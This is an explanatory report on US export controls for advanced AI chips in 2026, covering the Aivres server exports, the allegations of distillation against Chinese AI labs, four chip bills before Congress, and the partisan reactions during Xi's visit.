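In early September 2026 the New York Times reported on Aivres, a California server maker linked to the Chinese server company Inspur. BIS had put Inspur on the Entity List in March 2023 and added six of its subsidiaries two years later, but had not listed Aivres. According to Asia Times, the New York Times found that from April 2024 to February 2026 Aivres sent Southeast Asia at least $5.6 billion worth of advanced technology. Computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up over $3 billion of that. Chinese customers such as ByteDance and Alibaba ended up using the servers.

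Based on the reported facts, most of this business appears to have been lawful. Nvidia's chip sales to a company in California are not exports. The licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad, which the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in May, did not cover purchases inside the United States. An Inspur subsidiary in Singapore would have needed a licence for chips that Aivres could buy in California without one.

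The blacklisting of Inspur did not automatically cover Aivres. Arnold & Porter explained in *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) that, with the rule suspended, the restrictions applied only to the companies BIS had named and to parts of them that were not legally separate, such as branches. Aivres could sell servers to data centres in Southeast Asia, where ByteDance and Alibaba could rent the chips rather than buy them, which was generally legal.

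The affiliates rule would probably not have stopped Aivres's exports, though critics of the trade truce might see them as a reason to bring it back. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Inspur held 33% of Aivres, well below the rule's 50% threshold. The rule also did not cover American companies, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Was It a Bird?*. Aivres made many of these exports before the rule existed. BIS could instead have imposed a licence requirement directly on Aivres.

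The ownership of Aivres is not entirely clear. A listed Inspur company described it as a wholly owned American business in August 2023, then left it out of its next annual report. Some Chinese commentators have since claimed that a state-owned company not on the Entity List controls Aivres, but they cite no official announcement.

It is also uncertain whether any of the servers entered China. Asia Times wrote that some had, citing the Wall Street Journal's November report. But PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*, which describes a Journal investigation into Blackwell chips at an Indonesian telecoms company, quotes export lawyers as saying the arrangement complied with US rules. That makes sense if a Chinese customer rented the chips in Indonesia rather than importing them.

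Aivres may not be unusual. In November, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reported that at least two Nvidia customers in California had Chinese ownership.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. Developers often do this legitimately, for example to make a smaller and cheaper version of their own model. American companies object when a competitor secretly distills their models.

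The White House took up the complaint on 23 April 2026, about three weeks before Trump's trip to Beijing. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote in a memo that foreign entities, "principally based in China", were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He said they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection. He acknowledged that the resulting models did not fully match the originals, but said they performed comparably on some tests at lower cost, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*.

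Most of the public evidence at that point came from the American companies. Anthropic said Chinese laboratories had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, and Google described an attack of 100,000 queries on Gemini (Uren, 2026, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*). OpenAI made similar allegations in a letter to lawmakers. These companies can see their own traffic, so their evidence deserves weight, but they also compete with the laboratories they accused. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compared separating improper requests from ordinary ones to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack" (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*).

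On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a more detailed accusation. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and listed the American models each had allegedly targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). They accused Z.AI, for example, of extracting billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus. They also said DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of data it had obtained through distillation.

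The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies built their models. The companies' figures cannot support such a strong claim, because they count requests and do not measure how much the answers improved the finished model. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, had said after the April memo that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any particular laboratory. The agencies were more careful about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness" but not that the government had ordered them.

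China rejected the accusations each time. Its embassy in Washington called the April claims "pure slander", and the foreign ministry said they were groundless. In September the ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, said China's AI development resulted from "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). A commentary from Fudan University argued that the campaign against distillation reflected American unease about China's progress, especially its open-source models. Such unease may well be part of Washington's motive, but that does not answer the allegation about fraudulent accounts.

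The agencies said the Chinese companies had violated the American developers' terms of use. The unenforced diffusion rule would not have helped much, because it covered model weights, and a company that distils a model collects the model's answers without getting its weights. The government could have put the accused companies on the Entity List or sought to impose sanctions. But in April the White House promised only to share information, help companies coordinate, develop better defences and "explore" ways to hold the culprits accountable.

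Uren criticised the memo for leaving out chip controls, which he considered the government's most effective tool. A company that distils an American model saves on research and data, but it still needs chips to train its own. He pointed to DeepSeek, which tried to train its V4 model on Huawei's chips, failed and went back to Nvidia's, delaying the release significantly.

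## What would the export-control bills in Congress do?

In September 2026, Congress was considering four bills on different parts of this trade. The Chip Security Act targets smuggling, and a bill by Republican Representative Michael Lawler targets the renting of chips abroad. The MATCH Act would press American allies to stop selling China the machines it needs to make its own chips. The AI OVERWATCH Act would limit the Commerce Department's freedom to license chip exports to China.

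Three of the four bills were in the Senate's package. On 14 July, Republican Senator Jim Banks announced that his AI OVERWATCH Act would go into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence policy bill (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). A news report on his website (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Tech*, 2026) placed it, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act in the manager's amendment, a package of agreed changes that the senators in charge of a bill add to it together. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) listed the same three bills. Lawler's bill was not among them. The proposal to let Congress review licences for chip sales to China is part of the AI OVERWATCH Act, not a separate bill.

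Senators changed at least the AI OVERWATCH Act before adding it to the package, so the bills as introduced are only a rough guide to what the Senate would vote on. The House had its own versions, and some of the differences are large.

### The Chip Security Act

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would give the commerce secretary 180 days from enactment to require "location verification" on advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. Anyone exporting a chip, moving it between foreign countries or transferring it to a new user within a foreign country would have to fit it with location verification first. The method could use software, hardware or a physical security measure, but it would have to be feasible on the day the bill became law.

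The bill also creates a duty to report. Anyone with a licence or "other authorization" to export a chip would have to tell the head of BIS promptly on obtaining credible information that:

- the chip is somewhere other than the location given in the application;
- someone has diverted it to a different user;
- someone has tampered with it or tried to, for example by faking its location.

BIS would be allowed, but not required, to check a chip's location and ownership itself, keep a register of exported chips and their users, and make licence holders supply the information.

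In a second stage, the Commerce and Defense departments would have up to a year to study additional mechanisms, such as "workload verification" (checking what sort of computing a chip is doing). If the commerce secretary found any of them appropriate, exporters would have to adopt them within another two years.

The House version, led by Republican Representative Bill Huizenga, is slower and gives Commerce more discretion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to Roll Call. In June, Huizenga filed a revised text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), as a proposed addition to the House defence bill. Commerce would first study the options and report within 210 days, and the requirement would follow within a year. If either version took effect on 1 January 2027, Cotton's deadline would be 30 June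 2027 and Huizenga's would be 1 January 2028.

Huizenga's text would allow regular audits at the data centre in place of electronic checks, or regular statements from a trusted American operator that all its chips are accounted for. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could also waive the rules if they put too great a burden on American competitiveness and foreign chips outside the rules had become a problem that its other powers could not fix.

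The reporting duty also became weaker. The March text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), called for a final rule that "includes" a reporting requirement. Under the June text, the rule "may include" one. Rehman, a blogger who supports the bill, also objected that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, so a dishonest operator could hide violations before inspectors arrived. That seems right, though the text would not stop Commerce from ordering surprise audits.

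The House version would cost the federal government about $12 million from 2026 to 2031, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). That excludes what chipmakers would spend on the checks.

### How a chip's location can be checked

An inspector can visit a data centre and count the chips, but inspecting every site would be slow and expensive. The electronic alternative is ping-based location verification. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its internal secret key and returns the result, which proves that this particular chip replied. The server measures how long the exchange takes.

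The reply time limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives a reply 4 milliseconds after sending a request, the signal travelled for at most 2 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 400 kilometres. At the speed of light in empty space, the limit would be 600 kilometres. Even at that speed, a reply from Shenzhen, roughly 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds.

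A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that a chip has not gone to China. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of the chip's location, because network congestion can delay even a signal from the next building. The method also works poorly near borders. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a 4-millisecond reply to a server there would not show which side of the border the chip was on.

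A missing reply is even harder to interpret, since the chip could be in a smuggler's warehouse or just switched off. A skilled attacker might also extract the chip's secret key and use it to answer in the chip's place from another computer near the landmark server. That would probably be too difficult for most brokers, but perhaps not for a government.

The bill's location checks would not stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. The 36,000 B200 chips that ByteDance reportedly planned to use in Malaysia would pass every check, because they would be where they were supposed to be. The bill would also do little about chips already smuggled into China, since the requirement applies only when someone exports or transfers a chip, and smugglers would ignore it.

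### One chip, from sale to diversion report

Suppose Cotton's bill is in force and an American server maker has a licence to send a computer containing an Nvidia B200 chip to a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. The licence application names the building and the company that will use the computer.

Before the computer leaves the United States, it needs a working location check, probably through software from Nvidia. After it arrives, the chip replies to the landmark server in 3 milliseconds, which is consistent with the address in the application. If BIS keeps a register, the agency records the location and the user.

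Five months later the data-centre company secretly sells the computer to a broker, who ships it to Shenzhen, and the replies stop. When the server maker asks why, the company says the computer is being repaired. Then a customer sends the server maker a Shenzhen dealer's online advertisement, which includes a photograph showing the computer's serial number. The server maker now has credible information that the chip is in the wrong place, and must report it to BIS promptly. BIS can investigate the Malaysian company and refuse it further licences, or add the broker to the Entity List.

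Although a chip diverted to Shenzhen would still work, the bill would mainly give officials warning before the same broker bought another thousand, and make it harder for sellers to claim they didn't know where the chips were going.

Cotton's bill does not define "credible information", so it is unclear whether the server maker would have had to report the silence alone. Under Huizenga's text, by contrast, Commerce could require a report whenever the check still fails, after a reasonable time for repairs, to confirm that a chip has not been diverted.

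Cotton's bill may also have a more serious gap, because sellers who never had to apply for a licence might have no duty to report. In September 2026 a seller generally didn't need a licence to sell a B200 to a Malaysian company without a Chinese parent. The chip would still need a location check, but the reporting duty applies to people who hold a licence or other authorisation, and is based on comparing the chip's location with the one in their application. BIS could try to read "other authorization" broadly, but as written the duty looks weakest on some of the routes smugglers use most. In November, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) described new licence requirements for Malaysia and four other countries, which would narrow the gap.

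### Kill switches and new weaknesses

Critics worry that a location check could give hackers a way into the chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argued that the required features could compromise the systems that run on American chips, including those of allied countries. Any extra program that communicates with an outside server gives attackers another target. The added risk depends on the design, and a program that only answers timed messages exposes less than one that monitors what the chip is doing.

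Cotton's bill takes these steps in an odd order. It would make the first location checks compulsory six months before Commerce must finish studying whether additional mechanisms would introduce new vulnerabilities. Huizenga's version puts the study first, which is safer and probably worth the extra six months.

Nvidia has also said it wants no "kill switches" in its chips, meaning features that let someone disable them remotely. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, overstated the bill's protections when it replied that the bill "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". Under the House text, nothing in the bill may be read as directing the commerce secretary to require a kill switch or geofencing (which would stop a chip from working outside a set area), but that does not ban kill switches.

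Cotton's bill as introduced does not include the clause. Its second-stage study would have to examine ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could include disabling them. Nvidia's concern therefore has some basis in the Senate bill, but only for the second stage.

### The MATCH Act

Republican Senator Pete Ricketts introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* in April 2026 with Republican Jim Risch and Democrats Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer. The bill covers chipmaking tools that China cannot yet make for itself at a comparable standard and in sufficient volume. It defines sufficient volume as 75% of demand from China and the other countries it targets.

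The most important tools the bill names are deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon by shining ultraviolet light through a thin layer of water. The Dutch company ASML is a leading supplier. DUV machines need constant servicing by their makers' engineers. According to FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group that backs the bill, stronger export rules and an end to servicing could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years.

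Under the bill, anyone sending the listed tools to China would need a licence, which officials would refuse as a matter of policy. Existing factories owned by companies from outside the countries of concern, such as Samsung's memory-chip factory in Xi'an, would be exempt. The bill would also block a wider range of goods from going to particular Chinese factories. According to the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts (2026), these would include all sites belonging to Huawei, the chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Chinese makers of chipmaking tools would also be covered.

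The bills would close some of the gaps in the existing rules, such as CXMT's access to American tools. They would write the restriction on CXMT into law, so officials could not hold it back to avoid upsetting Beijing.

The Commerce and State departments would have to try diplomacy before applying American rules to allied companies. For ASML, the process would go like this:

1. Within 60 days of enactment, the two departments list the tools and factories covered. They start talks with the Dutch government immediately, and may offer it incentives to adopt matching controls.
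2. After 90 days, they brief Congress on the talks.
3. By day 150, Commerce issues the new controls on American toolmakers. The departments also certify either that the Netherlands has adopted controls with the same practical effect, or that it has not and diplomacy has failed.
4. If they certify failure, Commerce applies American controls to ASML's machines. It can lift them once the Dutch adopt their own, and must restore them if the Dutch later weaken those controls.

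The departments could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the Dutch were taking "concrete, verifiable steps". The extension would need the agreement of the defence and energy secretaries.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version on 22 April by 36 votes to 8, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Republican Representative Michael Baumgartner brought a substitute text to that meeting that gave allies more time (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026). Tom's Hardware reported in *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* that the House version also dropped a blanket ban on cryogenic etch tools, which carve features into chips at very low temperatures.

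| | Senate bill | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| List of tools and factories | 60 days | 90 days |
| Deadline for allied controls | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Final deadline if enacted on 1 January 2027 | 29 August 2027 | 28 October 2027 |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

The House version is slower, but it would be harder for a reluctant administration to avoid. Under the Senate bill, American controls apply to ASML only if officials certify that diplomacy has failed. If officials never certified this, perhaps to avoid a fight with the Dutch, they would violate the bill's deadline, but the controls would not automatically apply to ASML. Under the House version, the controls apply unless officials certify that every allied supplier has complied.

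### How American rules can reach a Dutch machine

ASML builds its machines in the Netherlands, so it can ship one to Shanghai without sending it through the United States. The United States still claims authority over many such sales through the Foreign Direct Product Rule. The rule can apply American export controls to a product made abroad if the product, or essential equipment in the factory that made it, is the direct result of American technology or software. BIS has used the rule to restrict foreign-made chips for Huawei.

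US export rules ordinarily apply to a foreign product bound for China only if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value, though some products have stricter limits. The MATCH Act would also allow controls on the relevant items if they contain any controlled American content. It would cover machines containing computer chips that were presumably designed or made with American technology, too. That would include almost any modern lithography machine, since almost every modern chip was designed or made with some American software or equipment.

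Commerce could also restrict the machine's components rather than the finished machine. ASML's ultraviolet light sources come from Cymer, its subsidiary in San Diego. If Commerce let Cymer export light sources only on the condition that they not go into machines for China, ASML would have to design a replacement or give up those sales.

The rules on servicing may matter more than those on sales, because they would affect machines that Chinese factories already own. The Senate bill defines servicing to include repairs, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting. An ASML engineer in the Netherlands could need an American licence to talk a technician at SMIC through a fault by video call, and the US government would intend to refuse it.

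BIS has leverage over ASML, which has American subsidiaries and suppliers, because it can fine companies or cut them off from American goods. It can't order the Dutch police to stop a shipment. Under the House version, BIS would also write to the heads of foreign toolmakers to explain the new rules and penalties. A court might not uphold every part of this reach, but a company that depends on American parts has good reason to comply rather than challenge the rules in court.

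American toolmakers such as Applied Materials would lose more Chinese sales under the bill, but their foreign rivals would be more likely to lose theirs too. The Senate bill would restrict the American companies by day 150 whether or not their competitors faced the same limits. The House text has a clause meant to protect them, under which nothing in the text directs officials to adopt controls that allies do not match. That clause is hard to reconcile with the text's own deadline for controlling American tools, and companies would probably argue over which provision prevails.

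### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Banks introduced the third bill in the package on 30 April 2026 with Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren and four others, including Cotton and Ricketts. The bill would write limits on chip licences into the Export Control Reform Act, so BIS could no longer relax them by publishing a new rule.

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) would require officials to refuse every licence to send the most powerful chips to China or to a Chinese-owned company elsewhere. The threshold is a total processing performance of 21,000, the same as in BIS's January rule, so the bill would ban the B200 but not the older H200. Chips first sold after 1 January 2026 would face a stricter limit of 4,800. That would stop Nvidia from designing new chips to fit just under the higher limit, as it once did with the A800 and H800.

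For the H200 and other less powerful chips, Commerce would have to send Congress the application and the proposed licence at least 30 days before approving it. The period would be 60 days for applications sent between 10 July and 7 September, when lawmakers are usually away. Commerce would name the buyer and the number of chips, and would certify, among other things, that:

- the government has no information that the buyer supports China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities;
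- the sale would not reduce the supply of chips for American users;
- the sale would not harm America's lead over China in total computing power.

The first of these could be very hard to satisfy for buyers such as Tencent and Alibaba, which are on the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Commerce would have to explain how the government could list a company yet have no information that the company supported the military.

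The bill as introduced would also cancel every existing licence for these chips. Commerce could not issue new ones until 14 days after it gave Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", a plan for winning the AI race with China. The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so the administration could end the pause quickly by submitting the plan early. But Nvidia and its customers would still have to apply again for any of the nearly 880,000 approved chips that had not yet shipped.

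In return, American cloud companies could send chips to their own data centres in many other countries without a licence, as long as they met security and ownership standards and kept most of their computing power in the United States.

The Senate bill would give Congress information and time to object, but Commerce would keep the decision and Congress could not block a licence. The House version, according to FDD Action (2026), would let Congress stop a sale by passing a joint resolution of disapproval within 30 days, as it can with arms sales. But the president could veto the resolution, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

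The version in the defence package looks milder than the bill Banks introduced. His office's July summary describes an 18-month ban on the most advanced chips. The original ban had no end date, but Commerce could have started changing the definition of a banned chip two years after delivering the strategy. The summary also lists certifications about American supply, existing limits on users and remote access, which resemble the conditions BIS already attaches to H200 sales. It doesn't mention the cancellation of existing licences or the pause on new ones. If both have been dropped, this version would mainly stop this administration from licensing Blackwell chips for 18 months and give Congress more information about H200 sales.

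Banks had proposed a similar measure before, the GAIN AI Act, which would have put American customers ahead of Chinese ones. It passed the Senate in 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the final defence bill after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia, as Lawfare recounted.

### Lawler's remote-access bill

The House had passed Lawler's Remote Access Security Act by the time Xi arrived, but the Senate had not. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had considered the bill in April 2025 (*Markup of Various Measures*, 2025). Lawler told Congress that controls on physical exports let China "access our tech through the cloud", Tang reported.

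The bill would add remote access to the activities that BIS can control under the Export Control Reform Act. With that clear authority, BIS could require a Malaysian data centre to get a licence before letting a customer in Beijing log in.

The bill would not itself prohibit such rentals. BIS would still have to decide which chips, customers and uses to restrict, and a future administration could decide differently. Cloud companies and data centres would do most of the work, since they would need to find out who their customers were and who owned them. A Chinese company could try to hide behind an intermediary, as smugglers do, so the effect of any restrictions would depend heavily on how carefully the operators checked.

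### Where the bills stood when Xi arrived

Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, had agreed to include Cotton's bill in the manager's amendment to the defence bill. But the Senate had not voted on the defence bill, and Roll Call reported that it was stuck until after the November elections. If the Senate passed it, the two chambers would still have to agree on a final text and the president would have to sign it.

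| Bill | Main sponsors | Main duty | Target | Stage on 23 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Senate: Cotton (R). House: Huizenga (R) | Exporters fit location checks and report diversion or tampering | Smuggling of advanced AI chips | Approved by House committee, 42–0; in the Senate package |
| MATCH Act | Senate: Ricketts (R), Kim (D), Risch (R), Schumer (D). House: Baumgartner (R) | Commerce and State seek matching allied controls, then extend US controls to allied firms | China's supply and servicing of chipmaking equipment | Approved by House committee, 36–8; in the Senate package |
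| AI OVERWATCH Act | Senate: Banks (R), Warren (D) | Commerce refuses licences for the best chips and notifies Congress before licensing others | Licensed chip sales to China | House committee approved its own version; in the Senate package |
| Remote Access Security Act | House: Lawler (R) | BIS gains clear power to license remote use of chips | Chinese companies renting chips abroad | Passed the House; not in the Senate package |

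## What did lawmakers demand during Xi's visit?

Senate Democrats wanted Trump to promise not to give up any more chip controls in his talks with Xi. They also wanted votes on the bills waiting in the defence package. Many Republicans supported the same bills, but when Republicans criticised the visit, they talked more about Taiwan and China's treatment of its critics than about chips.

### The news conference of 23 September

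Schumer had demanded on the Senate floor the week before that Trump "draw a line in the sand" before meeting Xi and make blocking China's access to cutting-edge AI technology "non-negotiable", according to IANS's *US lawmakers urge Trump to press China on detained Americans, AI chips* (2026). At the news conference he said again that Trump "must draw a hard line", and called him "the very first president who has negotiated away our export controls".

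In the floor speech, Schumer also asked for safety rules for American AI companies. He argued that export restrictions were the strongest tool for slowing China's AI development, and that safety rules would not necessarily make American companies lose their lead, according to *Schumer urges Trump to block advanced AI chip sales to China* (2026), a staff report on a New York news site. The two proposals support each other to some extent, because a common objection to regulating American AI companies is that China would overtake them, which is less likely if China is short of chips.

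Warren said Congress should set export policy by law instead of leaving it to talks between the administration and China that include technology executives. She said Nvidia's Jensen Huang "should be nowhere near the negotiating table" during Xi's visit. She had made a similar complaint in May, when Huang joined Trump's flight to Beijing during its stop in Alaska. "We all knew what was coming," she said of his late invitation, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on President Trump's Clearing the Sale of Advanced AI*.

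A statute would stop officials from relaxing a rule to please a company or a foreign leader. But Huang could still lobby Congress, as Nvidia had done over the GAIN AI Act.

Andy Kim, a co-sponsor of the MATCH Act, was the senior Democrat on the Banking subcommittee that covers national security and trade. After BIS issued its guidance on Chinese-owned companies at the end of May, he and Warren said in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren and Kim Statement on Trump Administration Failure to Close AI Chip* that the administration's failure to update its rules might have let America's best AI chips reach companies headquartered in China. In July, Warren used a statutory power to demand information from BIS head Jeffrey Kessler about how the agency enforced the chip rules, according to the committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute to Require the Trump Administration to Turn* (2026).

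On 24 September at least 19 of the 47 members of the Senate Democratic caucus signed a statement criticising Trump's loosening of chip restrictions. They also asked him to deliver more than $15 billion in security assistance to Taiwan, according to *US Democrats criticize lavish Trump-Xi summit as lacking substance* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dunya News. Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, said Trump was "giving away the store to China".

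Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, instead wanted an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards" for AI, and called a virtual hearing on the idea for the day Xi arrived. The scheduled witnesses included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has warned about the dangers of AI, and Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general. Khanna also wrote to Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, asking them to commit to a binding agreement with American laboratories. He said OpenAI and Anthropic had not agreed to testify despite repeated requests.

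### Was Trump the first president to bargain away export controls?

Schumer and his colleagues had been making this charge for more than a year. In July 2025, he and Kim joined other Democrats in objecting to reports that Trump was pausing export controls to get a trade deal, according to *Bennet, Senate Democratic Colleagues Sound Alarm on President Trump's Concessions to China* (2025), from Senator Michael Bennet's office. That November, after the truce, Schumer, Warren, Wyden and Catherine Cortez Masto wrote to Trump that earlier presidents "have refused to negotiate away national security controls" (Senator Ron Wyden's office, 2025).

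By then, Trump had clearly traded two controls, the licence requirement for chip-design software and the affiliates rule. Both times, China eased its limits on rare earths in return.

The chip sales are harder to describe as a trade with Beijing. When Trump allowed Nvidia and AMD to resume some sales in August 2025, the companies agreed to pay for it. *Top Senate Democrats Warn Trump AI Chip Deal with China Raises Legal* (2025), from Senator Mark Warner's office, described the decision as an exchange "for a fee". Sales of the H200 came with a similar charge. Trump told Xi about the H200 decision himself, so those sales may have been partly a diplomatic favour. But chip controls were "notably absent" from the Beijing summit in May, according to MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026), which partly attributed this to China having less need for relief from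 them.

| What the administration did | What it got in return |
|---|---|
| Dropped the licence requirement for chip-design software, July 2025 | China resumed licensing rare-earth magnets |
| Suspended the affiliates rule, November 2025 | China suspended its new rare-earth controls, as part of a wider truce |
| Allowed H20 sales again, summer 2025 | 15% of the proceeds |
| Allowed H200 sales, December 2025 | A 25% charge on the chips |
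| Stopped enforcing the AI diffusion rule, May 2025 | No known Chinese concession |

The White House's complaint about chip sales under Biden does not really answer Schumer's charge, which was about bargaining.

Trump was not the first president to negotiate with China over export controls. In November 2000, Bill Clinton's administration agreed to resume licensing American satellites for launch on Chinese rockets after Beijing promised not to help other countries build missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Trump, however, got relief from Chinese limits on minerals rather than a promise about weapons. Schumer could accurately have said that Trump was unusually willing to trade security controls for economic concessions.

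Schumer also said Trump was "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race". That was an exaggeration in September, because the B200 was still off limits and Beijing had let in only a small share of the H200s that Washington had approved.

### What Republicans said

Roger Wicker, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, made the strongest Republican criticism. He had agreed to put Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act in the defence package. The evening before Xi arrived, Wicker told the Senate that he would have advised Trump not to invite Xi for "such a lavish welcome". He suggested that Trump use the salad course of the state dinner to ask about the Chinese navy's harassment of Filipino fishermen, and bring up Taiwan as the waiters changed the wine. ABC News' *Trump is giving China's Xi a warm welcome* (2026), an Associated Press report, said Wicker also hoped for some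 progress on trade and AI.

Wicker had supported chip controls before. In September 2025 he proposed adding a rule to that year's defence bill that would have made chipmakers offer advanced AI chips to American firms before selling them to China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control, Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025).

Cotton, Pete Ricketts and Jim Risch had sponsored the bills. Cotton wrote in November that he had warned the administration "from the start" about smuggling and remote access, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*. Jim Banks, the sponsor of the AI OVERWATCH Act, had worked with Warren to get the bills into the defence package.

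Before the visit, the Republican-led House China committee released a video about Xi's rise to power that called him "the biggest opponent of freedom and liberty in the world". In December 2025, the committee had criticised Trump's decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. It cited an analysis that found the H200 had 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than China's best chip, and warned that the sales could help China catch up with America in total computing power, according to Fox Business' *Schumer accuses Trump of 'selling out America' after greenlighting Nvidia AI chip*.

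The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, had also introduced the House version of the GAIN AI Act in October 2025, hours after Trump said he had discussed Nvidia's chips with Xi. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Export Controls Backed by House After Trump-Xi Talks* (2025) quoted him calling the bill "an America First Chip Policy in action". The wording let him support tighter controls without attacking Trump. The week before Xi's 2026 visit, Moolenaar helped lead a House resolution calling for the return of two American scholars detained in China.

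Mitch McConnell and three other Republican senators wrote to the administration, asking it to go ahead with aid and arms sales to Taiwan. It had paused a $14 billion arms package after the May summit, and Trump had called such sales a "very good negotiating chip". Like Schumer on export controls, the senators thought Trump was bargaining with something that should not be negotiable.

Some Republicans were friendlier to the summit. Steve Daines of Montana said it was "very important" to see Trump and Xi working constructively, and called the two countries' relationship "too big to fail". He also warned against taking China's progress in AI lightly, saying that America had more capable models but China was ahead in putting the technology to use, according to IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026). His praise for the summit does not show how he would have voted on the chip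 bills.

Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, did not publicly signal support for the bills until December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His earlier support would have been especially important because his committee handles export controls.

### Why the bills still had no vote

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March, which allowed the full House to take up the bill but did not require it to. In the Senate, supporters of the three chip bills were relying on attaching them to the NDAA, which Congress nearly always passes. A president who dislikes one part of the NDAA has to sign or veto the whole thing.

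The plan also spared Republicans a separate vote against Trump's policy. Senators usually approve a manager's amendment as a package, so few would have had to take a public position on chips alone. But they could not vote on the package until the Senate took up the defence bill.

The Armed Services committees of both chambers approved their defence bills in June, MeriTalk reported. On 14 July, the day news of the chip provisions came out, Senate Democrats blocked the chamber from starting debate on the defence bill. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, told reporters that the bill had "become a referendum on the Iran war", according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). Democrats also objected to the bill's cost.

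The vote was 50 to 46, short of the 60 normally needed to start debating a bill over the minority's objections. The 53 Republicans needed at least seven Democrats to join them. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, accused Democrats of "the politics of obstruction" in a statement published by the political blog South Dakota War College (*Thune Calls on Democrats to Support the Bipartisan National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026).

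| Date in 2026 | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | House Foreign Affairs Committee, Chip Security Act | Approved, 42–0 |
| 22 April | House Foreign Affairs Committee, MATCH Act | Approved, 36–8 |
| 4 June | House Armed Services Committee, House defence bill | Approved, 44–12 |
| 12 June | Senate Armed Services Committee, Senate defence bill | Approved, 18–9 |
| 14 July | Full Senate, starting debate on the defence bill | Blocked, 50–46 |
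| 22 July | Full House, House defence bill | Passed |

The House made a compromise with the Senate harder when it passed its own defence bill on 22 July. Republicans had added the SAVE America Act, which would require proof of citizenship to register to vote and photo identification at the polls, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). Most Democrats oppose the act, so the two chambers would have to resolve their dispute over voting rules before they could agree on a defence bill that includes chip controls.

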